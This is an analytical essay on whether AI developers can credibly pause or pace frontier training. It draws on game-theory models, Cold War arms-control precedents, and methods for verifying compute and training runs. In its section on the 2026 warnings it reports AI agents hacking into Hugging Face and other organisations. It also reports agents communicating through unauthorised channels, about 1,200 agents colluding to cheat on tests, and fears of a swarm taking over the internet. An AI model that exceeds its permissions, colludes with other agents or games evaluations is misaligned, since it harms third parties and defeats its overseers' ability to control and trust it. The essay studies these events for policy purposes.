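In the safety policy it introduced in 2023, Anthropic promised to pause training if its models' dangerous capabilities outgrew its safeguards, wherever it stood in the race and whatever other companies were doing. In February 2026 it removed its commitments to pause unilaterally, a change that Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) describes as dialling back the language. Anthropic said that if one developer paused while others carried on with weaker protections, the least careful developers would set the pace and the world could end up less safe.

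The episode shows that the old promise only weakly constrained Anthropic. The company had written the policy and could rewrite it, so the only penalty was damage to its reputation. Rivals that had relied on Anthropic to stop would have been mistaken.

However, the reason Anthropic gave for dropping its old commitment is consistent with a stag hunt, and so is its conditional statement of June 2026. A conditional promise is weaker than an unconditional one, but rivals may find it easier to believe because keeping it requires less sacrifice. They still can't tell whether Anthropic dropped the old commitment because pausing alone would be futile or because keeping it had begun to look expensive.

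### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some work in the summer and autumn of 2026, mainly reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns by trial and error) and tests of unreleased models.

| Pause | What stopped | When rivals learned of it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summer | Reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks | 18 August |
| Anthropic, summer | Higher-risk reinforcement learning for several weeks, and some hacking tests | 1 September, after most of the training had resumed |
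| OpenAI, 20 September to 1 October | Training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models | By 27 September, while the pause was in force |

OpenAI's summer pause is a rare example of a developer keeping a costly promise. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), OpenAI had determined that Astra, an unreleased model, presented a "Critical" cybersecurity risk. OpenAI's published safety framework committed it to pausing development at that level. It had never paused for safety reasons before, and it also postponed its largest planned reinforcement learning run. But it was already rewriting the framework, so rivals couldn't assume the same rule would apply next time.

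OpenAI may have kept its promise because its staff could leave if it didn't. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) quotes Andrew Freedman of the AI safety non-profit Fathom, who argued that more researchers would have left without the pause. If so, employees can constrain a developer more effectively than customers or voters can. But a company that cared only about winning would also want to keep its researchers, so it might have paused as well. The pause is therefore weaker evidence of what OpenAI would do in a race if its staff were willing to stay regardless.

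M. G. Siegler, a technology writer, lists other explanations in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (2026). The labs might have been cutting their spending before selling shares to the public, running short of computing power, or trying to keep out competitors. They might also have been frightened by what their models were doing. All of these would look much the same from outside the labs.

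Anthropic's pause shows how little rivals could see of each other's slowdowns. In mid-August the company said that its most capable models would not require a pause if it followed the safeguards in its risk report. Axios described OpenAI as the first to back down. Two weeks later, Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported that Anthropic had itself paused some training for several weeks after incidents it disclosed in July. The two companies had probably been pausing at about the same time, and neither had told the public. If neither knew about the other's pause, each may have thought that it alone was falling behind.

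Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that each company was responding to its own models' unauthorised actions, although some people in the industry credited the employees' July statement. Neither company clearly followed the other. Nolan counted Anthropic as only the second leading lab to reveal a pause. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the pauses were a good first step but that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions.

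OpenAI's September pause came closer to that. A model in training had gained access to the live internet, which OpenAI had assumed was impossible in its safety case. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* reports that OpenAI stopped that run permanently and said its other work on its most capable models would wait until it had confirmed the repair and tested the system further. Rivals knew the trigger and the condition for resuming while the pause was still in force. They could have offered to match it, but there is no public sign that any did. OpenAI had not asked them to, and it ended the pause when its security work was done, regardless of what they were doing.

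### Osgood's small steps

In 1962 the psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a plan for easing the Cold War, which he called GRIT, for "graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension reduction". One side would announce a small concession, carry it out on schedule, and ask the other side to do something similar without making that a condition. The concession had to be easy to check and too small to endanger the side that made it. If the other side responded, the next step could be larger. If it did not, the first side would try a few more small steps before giving up, and would answer any attempt to take advantage.

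The best-known test came in June 1963, when President Kennedy announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other countries did not. Soviet newspapers printed the speech, the Soviet Union stopped jamming American radio broadcasts, and Khrushchev said his country would stop making strategic bombers. By August, the two countries and Britain had signed a treaty banning all but underground tests. The sociologist Amitai Etzioni called this sequence the Kennedy experiment and thought it supported theories like Osgood's.

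The effect of the American and Soviet concessions in June 1963 is hard to isolate, because the Cuban missile crisis had frightened both governments eight months earlier and they had been negotiating over a test ban since 1958. Both sides also gave up little. The United States had just finished a large series of tests, and missiles were making bombers less important. In Kydd's model, an aggressive government would also have made concessions that small.

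The Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev got a worse response in 1985, when he stopped all Soviet nuclear tests and invited the United States to do the same. American officials dismissed the offer as propaganda from a country that had just completed its own tests, and the Soviet Union resumed testing after 18 months. Gorbachev later made much bigger concessions, including a 1988 promise to cut Soviet forces by half a million troops. Kydd uses Gorbachev's case to illustrate the theory of reassurance. On that theory, the later concessions were persuasive because a Soviet leader who still wanted to dominate Europe would not have made them.

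An AI developer could copy Osgood's plan by announcing, before a large training run, that it would start four weeks late and wait another four weeks if a named rival also delayed. Unlike the 2026 pauses, this plan would have a start date, an invitation and a next step. Kennedy's offer was easier to check because nuclear tests in the atmosphere leave radioactive debris that other countries can detect. Embedded evaluators might provide similar evidence about training runs. Publicly inviting a rival to match the delay could also attract antitrust complaints like those that followed September's endorsements.

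### Whether restraint hands the lead to the careless

Anthropic's reason for dropping its commitment was that a careful developer that slows down alone may do nothing but let a careless one win. This is the usual objection to all such steps.

In the two-developer model, this objection seems too pessimistic. With the worried developer's estimates, holding against a racer reduces the chance of catastrophe from 70% to 50%, though the holder loses 8 points. But the model assumes that both developers are equally dangerous when they race. Suppose a careful developer's victory would cause a catastrophe 50% of the time and a careless one's 90% of the time. The risk would be 70% if both raced and were equally likely to win, but 90% if the careful one dropped out, so the objection would be correct.

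A careless developer might take more care once nobody was close behind. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, when capabilities are public, a leader takes more precautions as its lead grows. But a developer that was careless because it doubted the danger would have no reason to change, however large its lead.

It is also hard to tell which developers are more careful. If every developer thinks it is the responsible one, like the people on the thin ice, they will all take the objection as a reason to keep racing, including those that are wrong.

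The objection is strongest against a long, unconditional halt. A two-week pause would use up only about 15% of a three-month lead, and a developer whose rivals did not respond could stop offering pauses after the second or third. Patell and Guest answer a similar complaint about American restraint by saying that restraint is meant to make the United States safer, not to do its adversaries a favour. Rosenstock notes that cooperation is hard to start unless somebody takes a risk first. A developer with a comfortable lead can limit that risk to losing a few weeks of it. A developer that is level with its rivals may lose first place by pausing alone, so it has more reason to insist that they start pausing on the same day.

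## Making restraint observable to rivals

If two developers pause on the same day, each will soon want to know whether the other is still paused. During the pauses of 2026, rivals had very little way to find out. Checks on a rival don't have to be perfect, though, and the two-developer model gives a rough idea of how good they must be.

### How much detection is enough

Take the prisoner's dilemma, with p1 at 20% and p2 at 40%. Both developers have promised to hold, and one of them considers racing in secret. It gets 80 if nobody finds out. If its rival finds out early enough to rejoin the race on level terms, each gets 36. If d is the probability of such an early discovery, cheating is worth

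80(1 − d) + 36d = 80 − 44d

Each developer gets 57 if both hold, so cheating stops being the better choice once d, the probability of catching it in time, reaches 23/44, or about 52%. The rival's threat to rejoin the race is believable because, against a developer that is racing, it gets 36 by racing and only 16 by holding. Checks that catch slightly more than half of cheating in time are therefore enough to make both developers keep a promise that neither would otherwise have kept.

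Late discovery deters cheating less because the cheater keeps its head start. Suppose the head start raises its chance of winning the resumed race from 50% to 75%. Its expected payoff after discovery then rises from 36 to 48, and the chance of discovery, d, must be at least 72% to deter it. If the head start gives it a 90% chance of winning, d must be at least 93%. Above a 94% chance of winning, even certain discovery would not deter it.

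The time a rival has to discover cheating and respond matters as much as the quality of the checks. If each month of cheating carries a 10% chance of discovery, a rival that can still recover after 12 months has a 72% chance of finding out in time. A rival that can recover only within six months has a 47% chance, which makes cheating the better choice again. A bigger prize raises the required d, to at least 83% if a sole winner got 200 instead of 100. Penalties lower it. With the prize at 100, a deposit of 20 that the cheater forfeits on discovery cuts the required d from 52% to 36%.

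### What outsiders can see

A developer can cheat in a declared data centre or a secret one. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, therefore divides verification into checking that declared computing does what its owner says and checking that the owner has no undeclared computing. The table combines its methods with those in *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), which compares eight proposals for enforcing AI agreements.

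| What rivals want to know about | How they could check | What the method can reach | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| New chips | Follow each chip from the factory to a declared data centre | Nearly all new AI chips, because few factories can make them | Does not find chips already sold |
| Data centres and power use | Satellite images and electricity records | Most sites above about 10 megawatts | Does not show what the chips are doing |
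| Training runs | Inspectors, devices that tap the network between chips, power sensors, rerunning declared work | Declared sites with thousands of chips | Engineers have yet to build or test much of the equipment |
| Staff | Interviews, protected channels for whistleblowers, records of who works where | Any part of a project, with little preparation | Fails if the people who know stay loyal and lie well |
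| AI models that do research | Logs of what the models work on, auditors inside the company | Declared sites | The work runs on the same chips as ordinary customer requests |
| Better algorithms | Interviews, auditors, checks on training code | Organisations already under watch | A new idea needs no visible equipment |
| Hidden computing power | Sales records, spying, short-notice inspections | Clusters of 100,000 chips, and probably 10,000 | Small clusters look like ordinary businesses |

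Larger sites are easier to detect mainly because they produce more heat. A site with 10,000 H100s (a widely used Nvidia chip that serves as a unit of AI computing power) draws about 10 megawatts and needs large cooling towers. These stand out in a satellite image because the site takes up only about 2,000 square metres, and only 3% of US commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower. A site with 1,000 H100s can use the kind of air-cooled equipment found on hospitals and supermarkets, and one with 100 fits in a 12-metre container.

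The evidence for the 10-megawatt limit is thin. It comes from one computer program that looks for data centres in satellite images. The program found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge this and add that intelligence agencies may do better. But sites that a government was trying to hide could be harder to find than those in the sample, whose owners weren't hiding them. Koopmanschap and Barten don't rule out hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s.

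Counting chips gives a rough upper limit on how many anyone could be hiding. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but it has located the data centres for only 15%. Koopmanschap and Barten guess that a more thorough search would still leave about a million chips unaccounted for, enough for a hundred clusters of 10,000.

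Among American companies, known data centres are probably a bigger problem than hidden ones. A company uses the same chips to serve customers, train new models and do safety research, so a rival that sees a site drawing full power can't tell whether the company is keeping to a pause unless someone looks inside. Power readings for a whole site don't help if it also does other heavy computing, so *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends separate sites for AI.

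Algorithmic progress is even harder to observe, because a researcher can find a better training method with a modest number of chips and keep it secret until the pause ends. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 ways to check limits on research, some aimed at secret projects and others at organisations already known to be high-risk. It ranks them informally by weighing their effectiveness against drawbacks such as lost privacy. Probably none of them would be enough alone.

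Weak checks can add up, however. Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification: security features inside chips, network taps, sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, interviews, and national intelligence. If three layers each had an independent 30% chance of catching a cheater in time, together they would have a 66% chance, which is above the 52% threshold. The real figure would be lower, because a cheater that knows about all three will try to evade them together. Only the layers that rely on people are close to ready. Baker and colleagues expect that cheaters could get round the technical ones until much more research is done.

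### Why a pause gets harder to police

Detection that is good enough at the start of a pause may be inadequate two years later, even if nobody has cheated. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, derives this result for a leading country and a follower that jointly stop advancing their AI but continue safety research.

The follower starts six months behind. It advances partly through its own research and partly through diffusion, the spread of the leader's methods. Let a be the speed of its own research, G the gap in capability, and δ the share of the remaining gap that diffusion closes each month. If the leader stands still and a stays constant, the follower catches up in

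(1/δ) × ln(1 + δG/a)

months. Diffusion slows as the gap narrows, because there is less left to copy. In Gan's full model, where better AI also speeds up research, diffusion supplies 81% of the follower's initial progress and catching up takes 12 months. The leader therefore has 12 months, twice its apparent lead, to discover a secret advance and restart.

Both countries keep installing chips during the pause. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months but that research capacity, because of diminishing returns, doubles only every year. A follower that starts cheating later therefore has more chips with which to close the same gap. It needs only 8.6 months to catch up if it starts after a year of perfect compliance, and 5.7 months if it starts after two.

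Gan then asks what monitoring would deter cheating. Each country gets 2.5 if both pause and 1.0 if both race. A lone racer that escapes discovery gets 3.2, and the country it leaves behind gets 0.6. By the same reasoning as for the two developers, the chance of timely discovery must be at least (3.2 − 2.5)/(3.2 − 1.0), or 32%. If monitoring turns up evidence of cheating at an average rate of m times a month, the chance of discovery within w months is

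1 − e^(−mw)

so m must be at least 0.383/w. With a 12-month window, that means finding evidence after about 31 months of cheating on average. With the two developers' payoffs, and their 52% threshold, it would have to take 16 months or less.

Better monitoring costs more. In the example, each country pays 27m, and it won't pay more than the 1.5 it gains from a joint pause.

| Months into the pause | Months the follower needs to catch up | Cost of enough monitoring | Gain from the joint pause |
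|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 | 1.50 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 1.01 | 1.50 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.20 | 1.50 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.46 | 1.50 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 1.80 | 1.50 |

The cost of monitoring overtakes the gain at month 18.9, when the window has shrunk to 6.89 months but the leader's visible lead is the same as on the first day. Monitoring could still deter cheating after that, but the countries would rather race than pay for it.

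The time limit is sensitive to the assumptions. It falls to month 10.9 if restarting takes two months after a discovery, or if computing power doubles every three months instead of six. If the agreement also includes a verified requirement that the follower do as much safety research as the leader, a joint pause becomes safer and therefore more valuable, which extends the limit to month 25.5. Halving the cost of monitoring extends it to month 31.8, while doubling the cost rules out an agreement from the start.

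Rivals that are close together have less time to detect cheating. A follower that is six months behind but has as much computing power as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months, so deterring it from cheating takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. At the original cost, that agreement could never begin. If the two are exactly equal and any lead is decisive, no amount of monitoring works, but if a cheater needs a 12-month lead, an agreement can last until month 12.4. This is a problem for the leading American companies, which are probably less than six months apart.

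Gan says that the values the countries place on survival and control are not based on evidence, so month 18.9 is not a forecast. The direction of the result is more believable than the date, because it depends only on growing computing power and a fixed gap. But the model treats a country as having lost as soon as its rival passes the frozen frontier. In Gan's own simulation, a leader that failed to react during a 36-month pause would still be first to build AI that outdoes human scientists in every field. If being first to build that AI is all that matters, the follower gains much less by cheating.

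Deterrence also requires a country to be willing to carry out its threat to restart. In Gan's underlying scenario, development at full speed carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. At that risk, the leader would at first rather stay paused and fall behind than race, so monitoring achieves nothing. An agreement becomes possible only at month 6.1, once safety research has made a race more survivable, and stops being possible at month 10.4.

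Katzke and Futerman are more optimistic about imperfect verification because they think states are in a trust dilemma, so inspection only has to make each side confident enough that the other will cooperate. In their example, each state gets 10 if both cooperate and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (Their printed table gives the 2 to the state that cooperates, which must be a slip.) With these payoffs, a state should cooperate if it thinks its rival is at least 11% likely to do so. They expect verification to matter most at the beginning, after which trust would grow as each state watched the other comply.

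The developers' stag hunt requires more confidence, 53%, but an imperfect inspection could still provide it. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 30% chance that its rival is holding. If the rival passed an inspection that passes every honest developer and catches two-thirds of racers, that chance would rise to 56%. If the inspection caught only half of racers, it would rise to 46%, which isn't enough.

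Gan disagrees with Katzke and Futerman mainly about payoffs. In Gan's model, a cheater gains 0.7 if nobody notices, while in theirs a cheater loses 8. A regime strong enough for Gan's case would also work in theirs, but would cost more than necessary. A weak one could fail badly if Gan is right, which is a good reason to plan for Gan's case, a prisoner's dilemma.

### The terms of a draft treaty

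*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), turns many of these methods into treaty terms. The agreement would halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades, rather than just slow it, but the same checks could also be used to police a slower pace.

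The draft would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, slightly below what some leading models needed in 2025. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared facility under continuous monitoring. Countries would have to register their clusters within 120 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips. If inspectors couldn't establish what a facility's chips were doing, the operator would have to switch them off.

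Under the plan in MIRI's *Summary* (2026), a country that suspected another of cheating could demand an explanation within five days or request a short-notice "challenge inspection". Whistleblowers would have secure channels, and the United States and China would keep using their own spies and satellites. Challenge inspections would need the consensus of a council of those two countries, which seems to let either of them block an inspection of itself. But Baker and colleagues note that inspectors could presume that a party that won't cooperate is cheating, as they do in nuclear non-proliferation.

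The draft's limit of 16 H100s is far below what satellites can detect. By its figures, 16 H100s would take two years to reach the banned 10²⁴ operations. A hidden cluster of 10,000, about the smallest satellites can detect, would take a little over a day. To find smaller clusters, the draft relies on each government to search its own territory using sales records, interviews and police powers. This works against companies that disobey their government but, as the draft acknowledges, not against a government that is cheating.

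Progress in algorithms would widen the gap. Scher and colleagues estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given capability falls by two-thirds every year. At that rate, a dangerous project that needs 100,000 chips today would need about 10,000 in two years and about 1,000 in four. The draft therefore also restricts research, and would check compliance by interviewing researchers, tracking where they work and placing auditors in high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues think this is manageable because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills.

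Some of the draft's other terms would slow the decline Gan describes in the time a follower needs to catch up. The draft's council could cap the production of AI chips, and its research rules would cover work on more efficient ones. If computing power didn't grow, the catch-up time would not shrink. A country that wanted to leave would also have to give 12 months' notice and accept steps to limit what it could do afterwards.

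The draft assumes that inspectors can concentrate on new training because, as of August 2025, existing models did not obviously seem able to do research that would speed up the creation of superintelligence much. But models now do a growing share of the leading companies' research. An inspector who confirmed that a company had stopped training could miss thousands of copies of its last model doing research for the next one.

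### Guarantees built into chips

Chips that automatically record how they are used would reduce the need for human inspectors. In *Part III* of a series on "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees", Aarne and Petrie (2025) describe a small extra processor that sits beside an AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure. It could show how the chip has been used and guarantee how it will be used in future. For example, a developer could set the processor to block training runs above an agreed size. This would bind the developer more firmly than a published policy, which the company can rewrite.

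Rivals would have to trust the processor, which is difficult if one of them built it, because its designer might have left a secret way in. People have long suspected the US National Security Agency of weakening encryption standards in this way. Aarne and Petrie suggest that rival countries could design the device together and justify every choice to each other. Alternatively, each side could supply its own processor, and the device would lock if their outputs differed. Each side could also build the enclosure that protects the other's chips, since it would not want to leave a weakness for its rival to exploit. Aarne and Petrie imagine that duplicating parts might raise the extra cost from about 5% of a chip's price to 10%.

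Factories are another weak point. Aarne and Petrie propose randomly sampling one in every thousand finished devices and examining the sample in detail. If a cheater slipped in 1,000 doctored devices, the sample would include at least one of them 63% of the time. That would protect well against large secret training runs, which need many chips. But a thief might need only one doctored device to steal a powerful model, and the sample would miss it 99.9% of the time.

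These devices are not ready for this use, and the millions of chips already in data centres don't have them. The draft treaty cites an estimate of two to five years to develop chip security that could withstand a capable government, plus time to install it. Until then, the treaty would rely on inspectors at the site.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Some outsiders already work inside AI companies. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had given six staff members of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, access much like its own employees have. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each assessor works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

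Anthropic compared METR's staff to examiners who work inside banks, which makes the arrangement sound a little stronger than it is. Bank examiners report to a regulator that can order a bank to change what it is doing, and the bank can't end the arrangement. METR can publish its findings but can't order anything, and it has access because Anthropic agreed to give it. A closer model for a binding regime, mentioned in the draft treaty, is the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's practice of placing two resident inspectors at each commercial nuclear power plant.

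Outside assessors mainly help rivals by making it harder for a company to lie about what it is doing. If Anthropic announced a pause and kept training, six people with employee-like access would have a fair chance of noticing. But a rival also wants to know how large the next training run is, how much computing power goes into research, and how much of that research AI models do. A company has the most reason to redact these details because they are commercial secrets, and an assessor with a narrow scope may never see them.

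A two-month delay in publishing a report does the same harm as a two-month delay in restarting, because a rival can't react to a report it hasn't read. In Gan's example, a two-month delay in restarting cut the life of an agreement from 18.9 months to 10.9. An assessor could avoid the publication delay by immediately publishing one agreed sentence, such as "the pause is still in force", and adding the details later. If the sentence didn't appear on the due date, rivals would know to ask questions.

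METR works at both Anthropic and OpenAI, so it could be the neutral party that a conditional pledge needs. If both companies gave it the job, it could confirm to each that the other was holding to the pledge, without passing on either's secrets. The two announcements cover only these companies, so neither can be sure about Google DeepMind, Meta, Musk's company or the Chinese labs.

### A standards body and tests by rivals

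Hassabis has proposed a standards body for frontier AI. Such a body could define what counts as a pause, which would make reports from different assessors comparable. Without a common definition, one assessor might check only for training of new models while another also checked for further training of old ones. Both could truthfully report a pause while their two companies advanced at very different speeds.

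But standards for AI go out of date fast. In MIRI's draft, the head of the technical body could change a threshold immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it. A body that needed every company's consent to each change would probably be too slow. If the leading companies controlled the body, they could write rules that suited themselves, which critics of an antitrust exemption already fear.

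Musk has proposed that rivals test one another's models. Competitors have the skill to find flaws that a company's own staff have overlooked, and no reason to play those flaws down. They would also see any alarming result for themselves.

A developer racing a rival has reason to exaggerate the dangers it finds when testing the rival's model, because an alarming report might stop the rival's project. Companies could limit this by agreeing on the tests beforehand and letting a neutral assessor repeat any that a model failed. Testing a finished model also reveals little about how fast its developer is moving. It shows what the developer could build some months ago, while the next model may already be in training.

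### What inspection can cost

Katzke and Futerman discuss research by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because inspections that reveal enough to prove compliance often reveal enough to endanger the inspected country. Vaynman and Tristan Volpe add that the problem is worst for technologies that are spread throughout the economy and whose military and civilian uses look alike. Katzke and Futerman think this rules out arms control for AI in general, but not for superintelligence, because building it would need enormous data centres that a state could keep separate from everything else. Their argument is weaker now than when they made it in 2024, because the same models now answer customers' questions and do research.

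Leaks could also undermine the pause. In Gan's model, the follower relies mostly on diffusion, so inspectors who let the leader's methods slip out would help the follower catch up sooner. Halving diffusion would lengthen the 12-month window to 14.9 months, and speeding it up would shorten the window. Baker and colleagues propose using devices vetted by both sides to analyse data confidentially and report only whether the developer had kept the rules. The researchers would also restrict verification to very large amounts of computing, partly to limit the power it gives whoever runs it.

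Gan's model assumes that findings of cheating are always true. If a review every three months instead wrongly accused an honest developer 5% of the time, the chance of at least one false alarm over three years would be 46%. If any alarm restarts the race, the value of holding in the prisoner's dilemma falls from 57 to about 47, and the chance of detection needed to deter cheating rises from 52% to 74%. Checking each alarm before reacting would avoid most of this, but a real cheater would use the time to get further ahead.

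Inspection can also reveal who is ahead, which may encourage those close behind to cut corners. A report that a developer is under an agreed limit reveals less than its test scores would, and in a full pause inspectors needn't report capability at all. Pacing makes it harder to conceal who is ahead if the limit depends on what a model can do, because inspectors have to measure capability and the first developer to reach the limit has to stop in view of its rivals.

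## What followed the public calls to slow down in 2023 and 2026

The first big public call to slow AI development, in 2023, led to no agreement, so inspectors would have had nothing to check. The calls of 2026 led to several new measures and at least one delay. The two episodes are the best available tests of the stampede argument, but they are messy ones because the technology, the companies and the politics all changed in between.

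### The letter of March 2023

About a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, then the most capable public model, the non-profit Future of Life Institute published an open letter. The signers asked all AI labs to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They wanted a pause that outsiders could verify and that included every important developer, and they wanted governments to impose one if the labs did not agree quickly. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, and Elon Musk. (Some early signatures were fake, including one in the name of Xi Jinping, China's president.)

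The request included a threshold and a minimum length. But the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind did not sign the letter, which committed no developer to anything. Musk had registered his own AI company that month.

No leading lab announced a pause. Altman complained that the letter lacked technical detail about where to pause, and said that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time. Google said in May that it was training Gemini, a competitor to GPT-4. Later that month Altman, Amodei and Hassabis all signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, but their companies continued developing AI.

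Max Tegmark, the physicist who heads the institute, told the Guardian in September 2023 that many company leaders had privately wanted a pause but were trapped in a race to the bottom, and that none of them could stop alone. Tegmark had talked to these leaders, and his account fits the stampede explanation. It also fits a prisoner's dilemma, in which developers would also like everyone to pause. And an executive talking to a campaigner has a reason to blame the competition.

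Amodei gives a different explanation in his September 2026 essay. He thinks a slowdown "made little sense" in 2023 because nobody had a good use for the extra time. Models at the time could not act coherently in the world and were not capable of much deception or hacking. Studying them to prevent such behaviour would have been like studying bacteria to learn about human psychology.

If Amodei thought so at the time, its rivals' progress was not the only reason Anthropic kept going. In the two-developer model, his view implies that holding would hardly have reduced the danger, so developers had little reason to coordinate. The view is convenient for the head of a company that raced in 2023, but it is also reasonable, and it makes the letter's failure weaker evidence for the stampede analogy than Tegmark's account suggests.

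### The break-in at Hugging Face

The warnings of 2026 followed an accident. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its models had hacked into Hugging Face during a test, which it called an "unprecedented cyber incident", as Fatimah (2026) reports in *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an unreleased research model was mainly responsible. The models, which were running with reduced safeguards, communicated through unauthorised channels, exploited weaknesses in shared infrastructure and reached the internet.

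Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) describes an outside investigation that found about 1,200 AI agents had worked together to cheat on hacking tests, some of which were impossible. The others seem to have persuaded one agent to try an experiment that would make it fail its own task. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, wrote that compared with the incidents of six months earlier, this one felt more than halfway to an AI takeover. Cotra was not sure there would be another warning before it was too late.

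The incident bears on the most important number in the two-developer model, the danger from a single racer, because one company's test did damage at another company that had no part in it. Amodei drew a similar lesson, writing that every frontier company should act as if the incident had happened to it. Days after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic said that three versions of Claude had broken into the systems of three organisations during tests because a configuration error had given them internet access.

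Outsiders could check only part of OpenAI's story. The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* reports that the agents had been hacking for two months before anyone realised. OpenAI let in three researchers from METR and another non-profit, Redwood Research, but restricted them to the week of the attack on Hugging Face and gave them only a few days in its offices. To search the records, they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part. METR's chief scientist said the AI analysis was very credulous about the agents' own reasoning. Companies report such incidents voluntarily, so nobody knows how many others there have been.

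OpenAI said afterwards that it had slowed some research while it improved its security, and both OpenAI and Anthropic paused some training over the summer. Rivals had learned a lot about the danger but little about what either company would do next.

### A resignation and an essay

In the second week of September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in a thread on X that drew more than 115 million views in about a day. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model. Nairametrics' *Anthropic researcher quits, warns AI labs are ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026) quotes him as saying that neither company was acting responsibly.

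Coxon also explained why people who feared the technology kept building it. In the longer text that Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi* prints in Turkish, he wrote that many people at OpenAI had not really taken in the danger. People at Anthropic had, but they believed that nobody else would act responsibly, so they had to get there first. A good warning might change minds at OpenAI, but by Coxon's account people at Anthropic already believed it and raced because of what they expected others to do.

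Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). Coxon told Mills (2026), for *Scoop*, that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors, but that pressure to race forces people to cut corners. He said he had sometimes noticed what felt like excessive paranoia about OpenAI and China, which helped to justify pushing ahead. He had worked at Anthropic for four months when he resigned and would have received his first shares after six. He still owned shares in OpenAI.

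He was fairly hopeful about coordination. He thought warning shots such as the Hugging Face break-in had made deals on pacing among American labs more feasible. He thought a global race would be harder to prevent, and that preventing it might require a sacrifice such as a temporary ban on improving capabilities.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei gave two reasons for wanting to slow down. First, AI had been advancing much faster since about that summer, mainly because AI models were doing more of the work of building their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. Second, he feared that within six to 12 months a swarm like the one in the Hugging Face incident, but with greater abilities, could take over the internet through a network of hijacked computers, perhaps causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

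He also thought researchers could now use extra time well, because current models have many of the faults that need studying. He wrote that a slowdown could greatly reduce the risk even if it delayed critical capabilities by only a year or two. His plan had three steps.

| Step | Who has to act | What Anthropic promised to do alone |
|---|---|---|
| Give outside evaluators access like an employee's | Each frontier company | Start now |
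| Agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress | Companies in democratic countries, with government help | Nothing |
| Coordinate with authoritarian governments, chiefly China's | The United States and other democracies | Nothing |

Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) says that the only thing Anthropic offered to do on its own was to let others watch it, which is not the same as slowing down. That is accurate, but a developer in a stag hunt would also offer its rivals the evidence they need and wait for theirs before slowing down.

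The Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* reports that, for the third step, Amodei ranked possible agreements by difficulty. The easiest would ban a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. A harder one would require tests before release, and a still harder one would put a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. The hardest would slow all frontier development substantially. He compared the speed limit to Cold War treaties that capped missile numbers but let each side keep its deterrent.

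By his figures, the third step is hard to avoid. He wrote that democratic countries can slow down only by as much as they lead China, because otherwise Chinese projects would pull ahead. In November he estimated that the American lead was rarely more than six to 12 months. He hoped to gain an extra year or two, which is longer than that lead, so most of the extra time depends on lengthening the lead or reaching an agreement with China.

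### What the other leaders endorsed

*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports when three other CEOs responded to Amodei's essay, which appeared at 10 a.m. in Washington. An hour later Musk, who had pointedly stayed out of earlier industry calls for a slowdown, wrote "Dario is right." At 12:30 p.m. Altman agreed that developers needed to pace frontier development. At 7 p.m. Hassabis wrote that the direction was correct and that the details needed working through.

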